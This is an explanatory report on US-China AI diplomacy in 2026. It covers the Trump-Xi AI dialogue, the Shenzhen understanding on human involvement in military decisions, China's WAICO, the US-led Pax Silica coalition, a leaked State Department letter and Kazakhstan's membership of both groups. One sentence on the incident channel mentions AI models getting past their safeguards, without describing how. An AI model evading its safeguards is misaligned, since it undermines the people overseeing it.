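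The day after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump told reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He said that when a country is ahead, "you don't open it up to each other", and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) described the remarks as opposition to cooperating with China on AI.

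Taken literally, they do not conflict with the agreement. The agreement doesn't provide for joint research or shared models, which would be forms of integration, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down. Biden's officials had made much the same distinction before Geneva.

Problems are more likely once the channel is in use. A useful warning would have to explain what a model had done and perhaps how it got past its safeguards, which could reveal something about its abilities. Sharing methods for testing models carries a similar risk. Trump does not want to "open it up," so he may allow few such disclosures, and officials who know his view may not ask for permission to make them. He also said that he and Xi "didn't spend that much time" on AI, so the channel will probably depend more on Bessent's interest than on Trump's.

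Neither leadership wanted the talks to become a negotiation over slowing AI down, which each saw as a trick by the other. In the weeks before the summit, Trump had called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" that would help China, the International Business Times reported. Chinese leaders and state-backed media had dismissed warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

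### November in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. He also said Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue.

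The presidents met there on 19 November, during a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said the next day they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But the Lima statement appeared in both governments' readouts, and this account comes from a television interview with one American official. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry recorded Xi's call to keep AI under human control and Trump's call for cooperation, but described no specific safety mechanism.

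It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe a conversation between the presidents but mention no session where officials compared test methods or set up the incident channel. The governments may count that conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. The only reported result on AI is the understanding on military decisions, and neither government has published a text of it.

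At the APEC meeting on the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. On 16 November the Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he described as second-tier, and that American companies had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

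## How has Washington responded to the World AI Cooperation Organization?

The Trump administration does not appear to have published a position on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The clearest sign of its view is a leaked draft letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. In it, State Department officials warned partner countries that they could not belong to both an American coalition and a competing one. The American coalition, Pax Silica, was formed seven months before WAICO's founders signed their agreement.

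### What officials have said in public

Few, if any, named US officials appear to have commented on WAICO. The closest statements come from Jacob Helberg of the State Department, who expressed doubts about supranational bodies, and Michael Kratsios of the White House, who rejected global AI governance. Both spoke in general terms before WAICO was founded. US officials probably dislike WAICO, since it is both an international governance body and a Chinese project, but this is an inference from their general policy.

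After the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC), the administration promoted American products as an alternative. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), Kratsios told Asia-Pacific governments that August that "American AI is open for business" and described a new programme to export it. Six months later, in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the administration presented "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative to global governance. China also appeals to sovereignty when it courts developing countries, so the two governments are competing to offer independence based on their own technology.

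It is unclear whether any American official attended WAIC in 2025 or 2026, and the Shanghai government's count of delegations in 2026 does not resolve the question. The administration does attend some meetings in China. *US confirms delegation to Apec meeting in China* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that it sent a delegation to APEC meetings in Shanghai and Suzhou in May 2026. It also took part in the UN's first dialogue on AI governance in July, though only at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the Brookings Institution, reports that White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke there about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

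Congress's China specialists seem to have been just as quiet about WAICO. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, sent a bipartisan delegation to China on 18 July, the second day of WAIC 2026. The delegation discussed AI and visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, according to the USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), but the commission did not mention the conference in its announcements before and after the trip. The USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) of 23 July, a week after WAICO's founding, had no article about the organization.

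The House Select Committee on China, which investigates competition with Beijing, has paid more attention to the theft of American models than to WAICO. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, accused China of deliberate theft in the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). The committee does not appear to have issued a statement on WAICO.

The Kimi K3 model, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced at the time of the conference, caused more alarm in Washington. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Samm Sacks of the research institute New America writes that the model "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers". That reaction would fit an administration that thinks influence comes more from technology than from institutions.

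### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

Pax Silica is the administration's main attempt to organize other countries around American AI. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea launched it on 12 December 2025 by signing a non-binding declaration in Washington. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes it as an agreement to build secure and innovative technology supply chains. These run from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. The State Department coordinates the coalition and wants members to rely less on China.

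The AI Opportunity Statement is a separate and looser text, which the United States promoted at the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026.

| | Pax Silica declaration | AI Opportunity Statement |
|---|---|---|
| First signed | 12 December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Signatories | 24 by August 2026 | 35, including the United States |
| Main subject | Supply chains for minerals, chips and AI | Light regulation, joint research and private investment |
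| What signatories gain | Access to shared investment projects | No specific benefit |

Reported totals for Pax Silica differ partly because the coalition has grown quickly. It had nine signatories early in 2026, according to the host of a Hudson Institute event with Helberg. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Helberg announced 22 on 25 June. By 11 August, Tanner and colleagues counted 24. Their list of newcomers includes El Salvador, which Helberg had not named, as well as the European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

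Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement are separate, and reports that give Pax Silica 35 members confuse the two. Bahrain, for example, signed the statement but was not admitted to the coalition, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, commits its signatories to very little. They "aim" to promote regulation that favours growth, "plan" to cooperate on supply chains, and will "explore" exporting AI systems together. They also support both open and closed models. The statement does not mention China or prevent signatories from joining other organizations.

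Pax Silica offers more practical benefits, though they are still small. In July the State Department invited applications for three funding agreements, worth $1 million to $50 million each. The money is for a system to verify and speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. Helberg also announced a training scheme with Stanford University and plans for an economic security zone in Kazakhstan. These projects could help particular companies and ports, but the sums are small compared with the billions of dollars an advanced chip factory costs.

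China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit, before the American coalition Pax Silica existed. Pax Silica therefore cannot have been the original reason for WAICO. Some analysts still see a connection. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the Associated Press that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, as Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*. The coalition may have made Beijing keener to finish setting up WAICO.

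There is also little evidence that Washington launched Pax Silica in response to WAICO. The coalition began five months after China proposed WAICO, but it deals mainly with minerals and chips, which WAICO was not designed to supply. The administration had also called for an alliance around American technology in its AI Action Plan, three days before China's proposal.

### The draft letter

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department was preparing to tell partner countries to choose between the American and Chinese frameworks. The report, carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), relied on an internal draft letter and an unnamed US official. The draft was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The United States is one of them, so the letter would presumably go to the other 34 governments.

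In the draft, officials argued that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a "commitment" that a country could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They urged governments to "choose deliberately". According to Reuters, countries that also joined the Chinese framework would be excluded from the American coalition.

The unnamed official explained the purpose more bluntly, saying "you can't have it both ways". He or she doubted that a country could be a credible partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative China designed to advance a competing vision.

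The argument has gaps. At least 11 of the statement's signatories have not joined Pax Silica, so it is unclear what commitment they would break or what they would lose. The statement also does not specify which expectations conflict. WAICO's official summaries mention no duty to buy Chinese technology or refuse American investment. A conflict could still develop if WAICO adopted technical standards favouring Chinese suppliers, or if its projects gave Chinese companies access to infrastructure that Pax Silica is meant to protect.

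The draft is also weak evidence of settled policy. It was undated and named neither China nor WAICO, although the official's explanation leaves little doubt that it was aimed at them. Reuters could not establish when the department planned to send it or whether officials would revise it first. The department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington said that politicizing technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

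The letter was still unsent later in August, according to The Next Web. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) noted on 21 August that the State Department had not publicly adopted the draft's position. In early September, *Pax Silica или WAICO*, published by Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, said Kazakhstan was reportedly being asked to decide. This may have referred to a new American approach or only to the leaked draft. It is unclear whether the department eventually sent the letter, rewrote it or dropped it.

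### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, and Reuters reported that this had caused alarm in Washington. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June, and the country became a founding member of WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July.

Kazakhstan has reasons to want both the American and Chinese frameworks. Haidar (2026) explains in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* that Pax Silica could bring American investment in mines, energy, data centres and factories. China is a neighbour and one of Kazakhstan's largest trading partners. It offers wider access to its AI to countries that have none of their own, and Xi has promised training and AI centres.

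The United States also needs metals that Kazakhstan produces. According to The Times of Central Asia, Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Only Canada supplied more. Kazakhstan also produces copper, titanium and other metals used in electronics and power systems, and a company there plans to produce gallium, which is used in chips. Expelling Kazakhstan would undo part of what Washington hoped to gain by admitting it, though it would not stop this trade.

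The Kazakh embassy did not respond when Reuters asked about the draft. The government follows what it calls a "multi-vector" policy of keeping useful relations with competing powers instead of aligning with one. President Tokayev praised WAICO at the Shanghai conference and has offered to host its first meeting in Astana, the Kazakh capital. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist whom Haidar interviewed, thinks the country is unlikely to give up AI cooperation with China. He expects much to depend on whether Washington makes alignment a condition of continued partnership.

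The draft letter is the only known American reaction to the double membership. Washington's handling of the economic security zone would show its position more clearly than a letter, because it could quietly delay the zone or proceed with it despite WAICO.

The overlap between WAICO and Pax Silica does not seem to have grown when eight more countries joined WAICO at the end of July. Two weeks later, Reuters still described Kazakhstan as the only known country in both, and none of the eight was among the countries that joined Pax Silica in June. It is less clear whether any WAICO members signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which has more signatories. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department published the full list on 26 June, but Reuters compared WAICO's membership only with that of Pax Silica.

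### Should partners have to choose?

The argument for making countries choose is mainly about trust. Pax Silica's members are supposed to share investments and protect sensitive technology. A government with close ties to China might let Chinese companies into the same ports, mines or data centres, or give in to pressure from Beijing. That fear has some basis, since China used its control of critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs. An alliance meant to reduce dependence on China is less useful if Beijing can put similar pressure on the alliance's suppliers.

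Supporters of the rule can also point to China's aims for WAICO. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that when Chinese leaders call for "human control" of AI, they effectively mean control by Communist Party bodies. If WAICO spreads that idea, each new member adds to its legitimacy. The rule would also be easier to introduce now, while only one country is known to be in both groups, than after several more had joined.

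These are good reasons to protect particular projects, but Washington could do that without banning membership of WAICO. It could restrict who owns a data centre or handles its chips, and withdraw funding if a partner broke the terms. G42, an Emirati company, has proposed continuous checks on where the American chips in its facilities are and how they are used. Such checks would address the actual risk, while a country that left WAICO could still have a Chinese supplier in its network.

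A ban would also be hard to apply consistently. Xi has promised AI cooperation through regional groups as well as WAICO, and many of Pax Silica's members belong to those groups. Singapore and the Philippines are in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, Qatar and the UAE in the Arab League, and India in the BRICS group of emerging economies. If Washington counted the regional programmes as "duplicative initiatives", it would be asking close partners to give up far more than WAICO membership. But China could offer much the same help through those programmes if they were exempt.

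The demand is also in tension with Helberg's own case for Pax Silica. In February he praised Israel and Qatar for agreeing that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". Both are American partners, so the situations aren't identical, but a government in Central Asia could reasonably ask why the principle should not apply to it.

Some critics expect pressure to push undecided countries towards China. The China analyst Rui Ma argued that the letter might do the US more harm than good, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. In her view, the world sees one side using supply chains as a weapon while the other promotes open technology. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, writes in DigiChina's collection that WAICO is a bet on developing countries that cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules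 made elsewhere. She is not convinced the bet will succeed, because China's earlier technology governance organizations have seldom done well. If she is right about that record, an American ultimatum could make WAICO more important than it would otherwise be.

Uncertainty over access to the models is a more immediate problem for the American offer. Tanner and colleagues summarize a July discussion among policy specialists, whose names they withheld under the meeting's rules. Participants said many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance after the US government temporarily held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The hold gave foreign governments a reason to worry about depending on systems that Washington can block. Several participants also questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan or more money.

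The same specialists were unimpressed by WAICO, calling it "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They thought few African countries had joined, although ten of the 29 founders are African. China's offer of access is not secure either, because Beijing is considering limits on foreign use of its leading models. China could not easily withdraw open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but it could keep newer ones closed. Countries that depend on either supplier therefore have a reason to keep the other available, and the draft letter would penalize them for doing so.

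### The G20 statement

On 2 September 2026, less than three weeks after the leak, ministers from the G20 group of major economies issued a statement that China joined. The United States holds the group's presidency this year. The statement did not require any country to choose between the United States and China. Some commentators have presented it as Washington's answer to WAICO, but China's support makes it an odd answer to a Chinese organization.

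The G20 suits the administration better than WAICO would because it has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and American officials run its meetings this year. China also gave up little by joining the statement, since it could keep building WAICO while working with Washington in the G20, where both were already members.
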